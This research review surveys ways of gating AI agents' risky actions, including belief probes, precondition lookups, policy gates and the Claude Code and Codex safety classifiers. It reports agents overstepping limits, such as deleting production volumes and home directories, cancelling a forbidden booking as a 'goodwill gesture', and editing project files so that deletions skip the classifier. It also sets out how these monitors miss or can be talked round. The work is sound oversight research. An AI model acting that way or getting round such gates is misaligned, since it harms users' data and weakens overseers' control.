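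In 161 of the changes, the agent switched from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of those 161, all six answers stayed correct, so a belief check limited to those six facts would have found nothing wrong. The agent could still have been mistaken about something else, such as where the goal was.

However, the beliefs the agent reported, including how sure it was of them, seem to have some connection with what it did next. The researchers tried to predict when the agent would abandon a best move within the next three sentences. A predictor based on the agent's behaviour had an average precision of 0.27, and adding the reported beliefs raised this to 0.33. Random ranking would score 0.07.

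### What changes the agent's choice

Changing the reasoning text had a large effect. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, including its correct grid, and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The move that went with the borrowed reasoning then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the prompt.

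The researchers could often change the agent's move by inserting one sentence, which said that, on a second look at the grid, the agent's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched to the suggested move when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

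This makes the reasoning trace a good place to look for the belief the model acts on, at least in this model. But the inserted sentence named a move and stated no new fact about the maze, so the result shows only that the model follows suggestions in its own text. That isn't quite the same as acting on the beliefs written there. Inserting a false claim about a wall would have tested this more directly.

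Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 reasoning tokens, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

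The researchers note that the model may still use the information, since other layers or other edits might work. The experiment also doesn't directly test whether a decoded belief governs the action, because the probe read how decided the model was, not what it believed about the maze.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), came closer to that. The team used the same model in similar mazes and copied in activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the tokens where their probes read the map had no effect on the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when the team edited every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action.

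These experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that the model may go back to the grid's tokens when it chooses a move, while the probe reads a summary elsewhere that has little influence on that choice. In a coding agent, the summary might correctly encode that production uses the volume, while the agent deletes it because it misread one line of tool output.

### Evidence that beliefs do guide the choice

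Arghal and colleagues also found signs that the agent acts on the decoded map. They used a probe to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it, and the agent's moves were optimal on that reconstruction 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, so false beliefs may explain many of the agent's errors. But in an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a random move would fit the reconstruction fairly often. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is good, the figure was 37.4%.

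Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that models act on their beliefs, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions in which two answers compete. For example, they told a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then asked it what the capital was. They treat the model's internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs and its final answer as the action.

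To measure how strong each belief is, they take an activation vector from the model's reasoning and insert it into a separate run, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about New York, the vector counts towards New York. With n tokens and L layers, the dominance of belief b is

BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σ ψ,

where ψ is 1 for each vector that counts towards b and 0 for the others. Subtracting the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one shows which is ahead.

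For Gemma, the typical difference was +0.45 when nobody suggested a false answer, −0.22 when the prompt attributed a false answer to an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia. The models' final answers tended to match whichever belief was stronger.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether dominance causes the answer. They repeatedly added a vector encoding the losing answer during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance.

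These percentages can't be compared with the 3.6% from the maze. The maze study counted only switches to the intended move, while this one counted any movement towards the intended answer, even if the answer stayed the same. This study also edited activations throughout the reasoning, rather than at the last 12 tokens as the maze study did. The results don't contradict each other, because representations can influence answers in this study without being strong enough, or in the right place, to control moves in the maze.

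Dominance also may not measure belief. A vector for New York might make the name more likely without making the model believe that New York is the capital of France. When the instructions told Gemma to treat the user's claims as authoritative, the false answer was far ahead (−0.49), although the model had answered the same questions correctly without those instructions. Dominance seems to track what the model is about to act on, whether or not the model believes it. A gate could use dominance alongside a truth probe and hold the call when the two disagree.

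A model's confidence can also affect whether it answers a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted when the model would abstain, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

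The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, adding or subtracting a vector meant to represent confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. This effect is much larger than that of any activation edit in the maze. But the vector was built from the contrast between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where it preferred one only slightly, so it may carry a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer.

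Whether a model uses its doubt can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In another part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked reliably. An agent might similarly have enough doubt that it should not go ahead with a deletion, but stop to check only if its instructions offer that option in the right words.

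### What a correct read-out allows a gate to conclude

A gate can use a belief as evidence about the world, in which case it doesn't matter whether the agent acts on that belief. If the model has read the configuration files and its activations encode that only staging uses the volume, that is some evidence that only staging does use it. If so, deleting the volume won't hurt production, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. The remaining risk is that the agent is acting on some other false belief that the gate doesn't check, such as that a backup exists.

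Knowing the relevant facts doesn't guarantee that an agent will act safely. The wall collisions show this on a small scale, and Tang and colleagues' tests suggest it also holds for tools. The evidence from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues and from Kumaran and colleagues shows that internal states influence choices on average, but a gate needs the belief it reads to govern the particular call it is checking.

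A read-out that contradicts the action is easier to use, because the gate can act on a belief that the agent ignored. Tang and colleagues had the same model that ran the agent describe the situation in general terms and then review each proposed action, so the review used knowledge the model already had. The share of runs that another model judged completely safe rose from 9.1% to 72.3% for GPT-4o and from 18.3% to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safety instructions alone raised it to 53.6% and 55.2%.

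Copies of a recorded run with altered evidence, which can test a probe's accuracy, can also help a designer find the operative belief. Suppose the agent originally deletes a staging-only volume, and an early tool result in the copy says that production uses it too. These are the possible changes from the original run:

| Belief that only staging uses the volume | Deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
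| Falls | Stops | The belief may be operative, or the evidence may affect the two separately |
| Falls | Goes ahead | The model registered the evidence, but something else governs the action |
| Stays high | Stops | The read-out misses what the agent is acting on |
| Stays high | Goes ahead | The model probably overlooked the evidence |

A gate that blocks actions when the belief score is low would catch the second case. The third case is harmless in this run, but it means a high score can't be trusted in other runs. In the fourth case, the gate would let the agent delete the production data even if the read-out is accurate and the agent acts on the belief.

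## Can the premise be checked against the world instead?

Deleting a volume that production uses does the same damage whether the agent believed the deletion was safe, doubted it, or never considered it. A gate can therefore determine what must be true for the deletion to be safe and check that directly, without using the agent's beliefs.

### Looking up a volume before deleting it

The gate takes the volume's ID from the tool call. It shouldn't rely on the agent's description of the volume, because the description may contain the mistake. It then sends read-only queries to the cloud provider.

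| Premise | Query | Reason to block | Answer that settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staging uses the volume | List every environment that mounts this ID | Production is on the list | Only staging appears, but the gate's access token can't see production |
| A backup exists elsewhere | List the backups and where each one is stored | There are none, or they are all on the volume itself | A backup exists, but nobody has tried restoring it |
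| The user's team owns the volume | Read the owner field | Another team owns it | The field is empty |

If Railway's records were accurate, either of the first two queries would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the volume held both the production database and its backups.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that run after an action to see whether it worked, and return true, false or unknown. A check before an action can use the same three results. If the action is irreversible and the result is unknown, the agent should ask someone before acting.

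Like a source that the agent cites, a lookup counts only if it concerns the exact thing the action would affect. In an example from *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent had to delete several email aliases if they were still dormant. After deleting one, it was about to delete another, but the record didn't show that it had checked the second alias. The guard sent the call to a human.

### Conditions that follow from the command

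A program can derive some premises from the command itself, as *StateMirror* does. Among 2,508 actions from coding agents' failed runs, it caught 72% of those with a false premise and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Three recent language models, judging the same actions from a summary of the code, caught 45–54% and wrongly flagged 17–39%.

Finding the premise was much harder than checking it. StateMirror missed 390 actions, but the lookup was at fault in only 13. Nearly three quarters of the misses happened before the lookup, mostly because the program hadn't derived the condition from the command or its code.

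Most of these mistakes would have done little damage, because a command that needs a missing file stops with an error. In 79 live tasks, blocking such commands cut the agent's running time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking. Deleting the wrong volume is more dangerous because the command succeeds.

*Look Before You Leap* measured silent mistakes of this kind in code edits. When an edit specified lines by number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did so, provided the program refused ambiguous matches. The quoted text acts as a precondition inside the action. A cloud provider could similarly accept conditional deletions, such as "delete this volume if only staging uses it". This would also leave no time for the facts to change between the check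 and the deletion.

### Four gates for an airline agent

You can't tell from a command what a company's policy allows, so someone has to write those conditions down. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) did this for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes a database through tools. It must follow a written policy, but the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

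With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures were silent: the database ended up wrong, although no tool had returned an error.

Each gate is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database. It either allows the call, or refuses it and gives the agent a reason. The table shows how many calls each gate refused over several sets of runs. A refusal was correct if the benchmark's reference solution didn't make that change.

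| Gate | What it refuses | Correct refusals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken | 161 | 0 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 2 | 40 |
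| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time it fired. Across the four gates, 60 of 302 refusals (20%) stopped a correct change. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of correct changes that the gates let through.

The gates still helped overall. Over five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the gain was 12.3 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the repeat used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new ones.

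Most of the benefit seems to come from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues also tested five gates together, removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. These differences may be noise, but they are no evidence that the other gates helped the agent finish more tasks.

In one task, a customer gives false details to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the database directly instead of relying on the customer's story, so it doesn't matter whether the agent believes the story. On another task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

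The main result comes from gpt-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024. GPT-5.2 is more capable, though also no longer current, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates on three tasks where they fired.

The gates didn't help on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because of a bug in a gate. The check therefore belongs inside the tool where possible. A check in Railway's own system would have protected PocketOS's data from any agent, including one without a gate.

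### Why the gain varies between agents

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a similar gate on the airline tasks, using 16 rules that a language model had extracted from the policy. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B went from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could be chance.

The two models made different mistakes. Without the gate, Qwen3-235B broke one of the rules in 24 of 100 runs, and the newer Qwen3.6-35B did so in 7 of 200. Qwen3.6-35B more often chose the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details for a change that the policy allowed. Checking a database can confirm that a flight exists, but not that the customer wanted it.

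Zhang and colleagues also tried giving Qwen3-235B the relevant database facts and rules without blocking anything. Success rose to 52%, and the number of forbidden changes fell from 26 to 4. Much of the gate's benefit may therefore come from giving the agent the right information. But information alone didn't always stop the agent from making forbidden changes. In another version, the gate refused a forbidden change once and then allowed it if the agent repeated the request. The agent made eight forbidden changes this way, including one where it acknowledged that a booking didn't qualify for cancellation but cancelled it anyway as a "goodwill gesture".

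In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a gate to enforce 45 rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They reviewed the rules by hand. Agents based on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. Their success rate was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with it, not a significant difference. A gate can reliably prevent the violations its rules describe, but it raises success only if those violations were a common cause of failure.

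### ToolGate's store of trusted facts

The airline gates read a database that already existed. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, build a store of trusted facts as the agent works. Each entry has a name, a value and a type, such as a location whose value is the text "New York". Each tool *t* has a contract,

{P} t {Q}

where P is a precondition on the store and Q is a postcondition on the tool's result. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving that programs are correct. ToolGate runs the tool only if P holds, and adds the result to the store only if it satisfies Q.

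In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather tool's precondition is that the store contains a location, which it does. The tool returns a temperature and "sunny", but its postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the result and calls a second tool, which returns the same temperature and conditions plus the humidity. The user hadn't asked for the humidity, so the contract was stricter than it needed to be, though here the only consequence was an extra call.

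This design offers less protection for deletions. A postcondition can detect a bad result only after the volume is gone, so only the precondition can prevent the loss. The preconditions in the published examples are very simple and check that the store contains a location, but not that it is the right one. The first entries in the store also come from the user's request, so a false premise in the request could enter the store as a trusted fact.

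Contracts helped agents finish tasks. The table shows GPT-5.2's average success on three kinds of task from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tool servers.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |

Postconditions contributed more than preconditions, which fits tasks where a bad search result is a bigger problem than an irreversible action. On this benchmark, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran and the results of another 11.8%. The most common reason for rejecting a call beforehand was an invented value, such as a file ID that didn't exist. These figures measure how well agents finish tasks, not how much damage the checks prevent.

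### Checking general facts by retrieval

An agent may also rely on a public fact, such as whether a version of a database supports a certain command. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, check the premises of a user's question before the model answers it:

1. A language model rewrites the question as a relation. "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for Best Director?" becomes Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Best Director).
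2. A search finds the closest entries in a source such as a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges whether those entries contradict the question's premise.
4. If they do, the system adds a warning to the question.

The next table compares the best retrieval method on each test set with simply asking GPT-4o-mini whether there was a false premise.

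| Test set | Asking: caught | Asking: false alarms | Retrieval: caught | Retrieval: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ, questions about the arts | 44% | 27% | 94% | 1% |
| CREAK, commonsense claims | 73% | 10% | 93% | 9% |
| FEVER, claims based on Wikipedia | 19% | 2% | 94% | 16% |

Retrieval helped a great deal, but the best method differed between test sets. The one that did best on CREAK caught only 9% of the false premises in KG-FPQ. The tests favour retrieval because the source is known to cover the subject, and the questions in KG-FPQ even come from the same kind of knowledge graph that the system searches.

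No public source records which environments use a company's volumes, so the company would need its own inventory. Some entries will be missing, and in those cases the gate can't distinguish a false premise from a true one that wasn't recorded.

### Who writes the preconditions?

Writing rules by hand takes time, and the baggage gate shows how easy it is to get them wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead used a language model to extract rules from the airline and retail policies. Many of the extracted rules couldn't work. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that authenticate users. An automatic check for such faults repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

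With the remaining rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

A rule can also pass an automatic check but be wrong in practice. Yu and colleagues looked for such rules by replaying recorded runs to see which calls the gate would have blocked. In their development domain, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs. Replaying old runs would probably have exposed the error in the baggage gate too.

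Even careful rules leave gaps. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a language model judged that agents broke the written policy in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% with it, even though the gate blocked everything its rules forbid. Some of the remaining cases may be the judge's mistakes, but the written policy also contains requirements that the rules leave out. Rules for a coding agent would probably leave more gaps, because an agent with a command line can do almost anything, while an airline agent has a few dozen tools at most.

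### Premises with no reliable source

The user's intent is usually the hardest premise to look up. Yu and colleagues' gate allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or has dealt with them before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused because the recipient's account number appeared only in that file. Refusing was reasonable, since an attacker could have altered the file, but it also stopped a legitimate payment. The gate had no trusted record showing whether the user meant this account.

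A gate can use a language model to interpret the situation, but enforcing that interpretation can make the agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tried this on PM-Bench, which tests whether agents carry out planned actions at the right moment. The gate blocked about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, although 17 of those choices were correct. The agent scored 0.55 with this gate and 0.63 with no help.

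Even when a source exists, it may be wrong. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents worked through projects while the gate kept a record of which steps were finished. With the gate, Qwen3-235B completed 98% of the projects without a mistake. This fell to 72% when the researchers added an average of 0.8 random errors per project to the record, and to 41% when they added 1.9. Formal proofs don't remove this risk. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate applies its rules correctly, but they note that the protection depends on the gate receiving accurate observations and seeing every consequential call.

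### What a belief read-out could still add

If lookups take time, a gate could use the agent's belief to decide which ones to run. Let *p* be the probability that a premise is true, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead on a false premise, and *c* the cost of looking it up. Skipping the lookup risks an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so if the lookup is accurate, it is worth running whenever

1 − p > c / L.

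These are the break-even points for three invented cases:

| Action and check | Loss if wrong | Cost of check | Check if the doubt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume; query the provider | 1,000 hours | 2 seconds | 1 in 1,800,000 |
| Delete a volume; ask a colleague | 1,000 hours | 5 minutes | 1 in 12,000 |
| Edit a file with saved earlier versions; run a test | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 in 5 |

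No study discussed so far shows a read-out accurate enough to justify skipping the checks in the first two rows. Before an irreversible action, the gate should run every quick lookup available, whatever the agent seems to believe.

A read-out is more useful for everyday actions like the one in the third row, where an agent may rely on dozens of premises and checking them all would take more effort than it saves. The gate could check the most doubtful premises first. That would leave the agent's confident errors until last, so the gate should also check some of the other premises at random.

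Read-outs could add the most where there is nothing to look up. If an agent is about to book the 9 a.m. flight and a read-out shows that it is unsure whether the customer wants that flight or the one at noon, the gate can send the customer a question. This would catch a misunderstanding only if the agent had some doubt about it. But agents seldom ask such questions unprompted, so catching even these misunderstandings would be an improvement.

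A read-out might also reveal an error in the source. Suppose the inventory lists only staging as using a volume, but the agent has read a configuration file that mounts it in production. The lookup would pass, while an accurate read-out would show that the agent doubts the premise. The inventory may be out of date, or the agent may have misread the file. Either way, someone should check before the agent deletes the volume. None of the lookup studies described here also used belief read-outs, so it isn't known how often the two would disagree, or which would usually be right.

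## How well do the gates now in use perform, and how many errors can a gate afford?

Two widely used coding agents already have gates. Anthropic's Claude Code has auto mode, which became the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review. In both, a language model judges risky actions without reading the agent's beliefs. A belief check would have to improve on these gates to be worth adding.

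### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without a check. Checking them would slow down routine coding, and the user can review them later through version control.
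3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a separate language model. This covers shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, "block" or "allow", under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it outputs "allow", the action runs. If it outputs "block", the classifier processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions, along with exceptions and guidance on what counts as the user's permission.

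The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's text because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by asserting that it owns the thing it wants to delete. It removes tool results because they can contain text from strangers, including instructions meant to mislead a model. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

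### Checking consent instead of facts

Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the dangers auto mode should stop. Its example is an agent that thinks a resource is only for testing when others share it, which is apparently what happened at PocketOS. But the classifier lacks the evidence to recognise such a mistake. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation as a consequence of removing tool results from the classifier's input.

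The classifier partly makes up for this by checking whether the user consented to the action. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks the cancellation because the user never named that job. This check doesn't establish whether the agent picked the right job, so it can block correct choices as well as wrong ones.

Auto mode would probably have blocked the PocketOS deletion for the same reason. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it and the user didn't name it. But requiring the user's consent doesn't protect the data when the user shares the agent's false belief. If Crane had asked the agent to delete that volume, thinking that only staging used it, his request could have overridden the block, because a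 message describing the exact action overrides most of the blocking rules, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

Another rule covers forced deletions whose target is a variable that stands for a path. If the variable's value came only from the output of an earlier command, the classifier blocks the deletion because it can't determine what would be removed. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path, which identifies the directory to be deleted but not its contents.

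Mistakes about variables cause accidents. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory, then deleted the user's real home directory by mistake. Most of these users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or Auto-review.

### Auto mode's error rates

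Anthropic measured the classifier's mistakes on real sessions:

| | Wrongly blocked (10,000 tool calls) | Missed (52 overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The tool calls came from Anthropic's own employees. The overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

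In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. These are mistakes about permission, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 actions rested on a false premise, so 17% is not a measured miss rate for false premises.

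When a gate wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### How people compare

Without a classifier, users have to approve each action themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

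Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the real command stayed the same. Auto mode then judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

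| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Using both would have blocked 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

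The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favors a classifier that reads commands. A routine-looking deletion of the wrong volume would be harder for both the testers and the classifier to catch, though someone who knows the company's systems might do better than the classifier.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole job than to repeated questions about single commands.

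### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where commands can change files only in certain places. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. When the agent requests an action outside it, Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It could therefore check whether a job number came from a query. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. In principle, it could find out which environments use a volume before approving the deletion.

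*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In tests, the reviewer (GPT-5.4 Thinking at low effort) denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The 0.9% it denied may not all be false positives, because Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with users' own approvals, and Anthropic's study suggests that users approve some requests they shouldn't.

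### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gave auto mode a much harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but many requests left the exact targets or the scope open. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets each request covered.

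The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

File edits account for the difference between 81% and 70%. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary files inside the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list directly, and auto mode lets such edits through unchecked. This partly reflects how the researchers built the environments, but some real projects also keep important settings in project files.

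The remaining difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the kind of action tested. In Anthropic's examples, the command itself often looks dangerous. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a wrong command differed from a right one by a few characters in a name. The classifier rarely flagged a command that deleted a single wrong branch, but it flagged commands more often when they listed several. It also never received the query results that showed who owned each job. As Ji and colleagues point out, the two rates describe different workloads, so they don't contradict each other.

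The classifier also performed poorly when the stakes were higher. On low-impact targets, such as a development queue, auto mode blocked 12% of unsafe actions and 9% of safe ones. On high-impact targets, such as a production queue, it blocked 25% of unsafe actions and 35% of safe ones. The file edits that skipped the classifier lower the figures for unsafe actions, but the classifier blocked more actions of both kinds on high-impact targets without becoming much better at identifying the unsafe ones.

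This test is probably more informative about false premises than Anthropic's 52 cases. An agent that cancels a colleague's job because it mistakes the job for the user's is acting on a false premise, and its command looks just like a correct one. But the labels recorded whether the agents had permission, not what they believed, and some agents may have overstepped knowingly. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The researchers also ran each request only once, in simulated environments.

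### Facts that Anthropic has added

Anthropic has changed auto mode since that test. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, and receives some facts about the world. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether there are any. This checks the premise "no uncommitted work will be lost" directly, without relying on what the agent believes.

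The second addition is a check on where code is being pushed. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one could leak it. Anthropic announced that the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push. The documentation describes a weaker check, in which the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host, its name or something in the messages and commands it can read indicates otherwise. If the agent runs a command to look up the repository's visibility, the output doesn't reach the classifier. The gate could therefore rely on the same false assumption as the agent.

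Companies can supply other facts themselves through a script that Claude Code runs after a tool call. The script can attach a note to the result, which the classifier then reads. When an agent lists storage volumes, for example, the script could look up each one in the company's inventory and note which environments use it. The classifier could then block a deletion because production uses the volume, and not only because the user never named it.

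### Why rare mistakes make false alarms expensive

A gate's error rates need to be considered alongside how often agents act on false premises. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions rest on a false premise. That rate is an assumption, but not an absurd one. In an audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, which is about 20 per 10,000 actions if each run had 13 actions, and fewer if runs were longer.

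If a gate misses a share *m* of the 20 bad actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the 9,980 good ones, it raises

20(1 − m) + 9,980f

alerts. With auto mode's rates, *m* is 0.17 and *f* is 0.004. The gate catches about 17 of the bad actions and raises about 40 false alarms, so 17 of its 57 alerts are right.

A detector that misclassifies 14% of good actions and 14% of bad ones would also catch 17 bad actions, but it would raise 1,414 alerts. That 14% is roughly the overall error rate of Healy and colleagues' probe, which is 86.4% accurate.

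| Error rates | Bad actions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 17 | 40 | 29% |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 19 | 848 | 2% |
| Wrong 14% of the time either way | 17 | 1,397 | 1% |
| Auto mode in the ambiguous test | 4 | 1,976 | 0.2% |

The last row is a pessimistic case, since ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests. It also shows why precision measured on a benchmark doesn't apply to ordinary work. In Ji and colleagues' test, 27 of the 49 blocked actions were unsafe, so 55% of the blocks were right, but more than half of all the actions in the test were unsafe. With the same error rates and only 20 bad actions in 10,000, just 0.2% of the blocks would be right.

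A gate that misses 17% would need a false-positive rate of about 0.17% for half of its alerts to be right. Researchers often report how much a probe catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, about six times too high.

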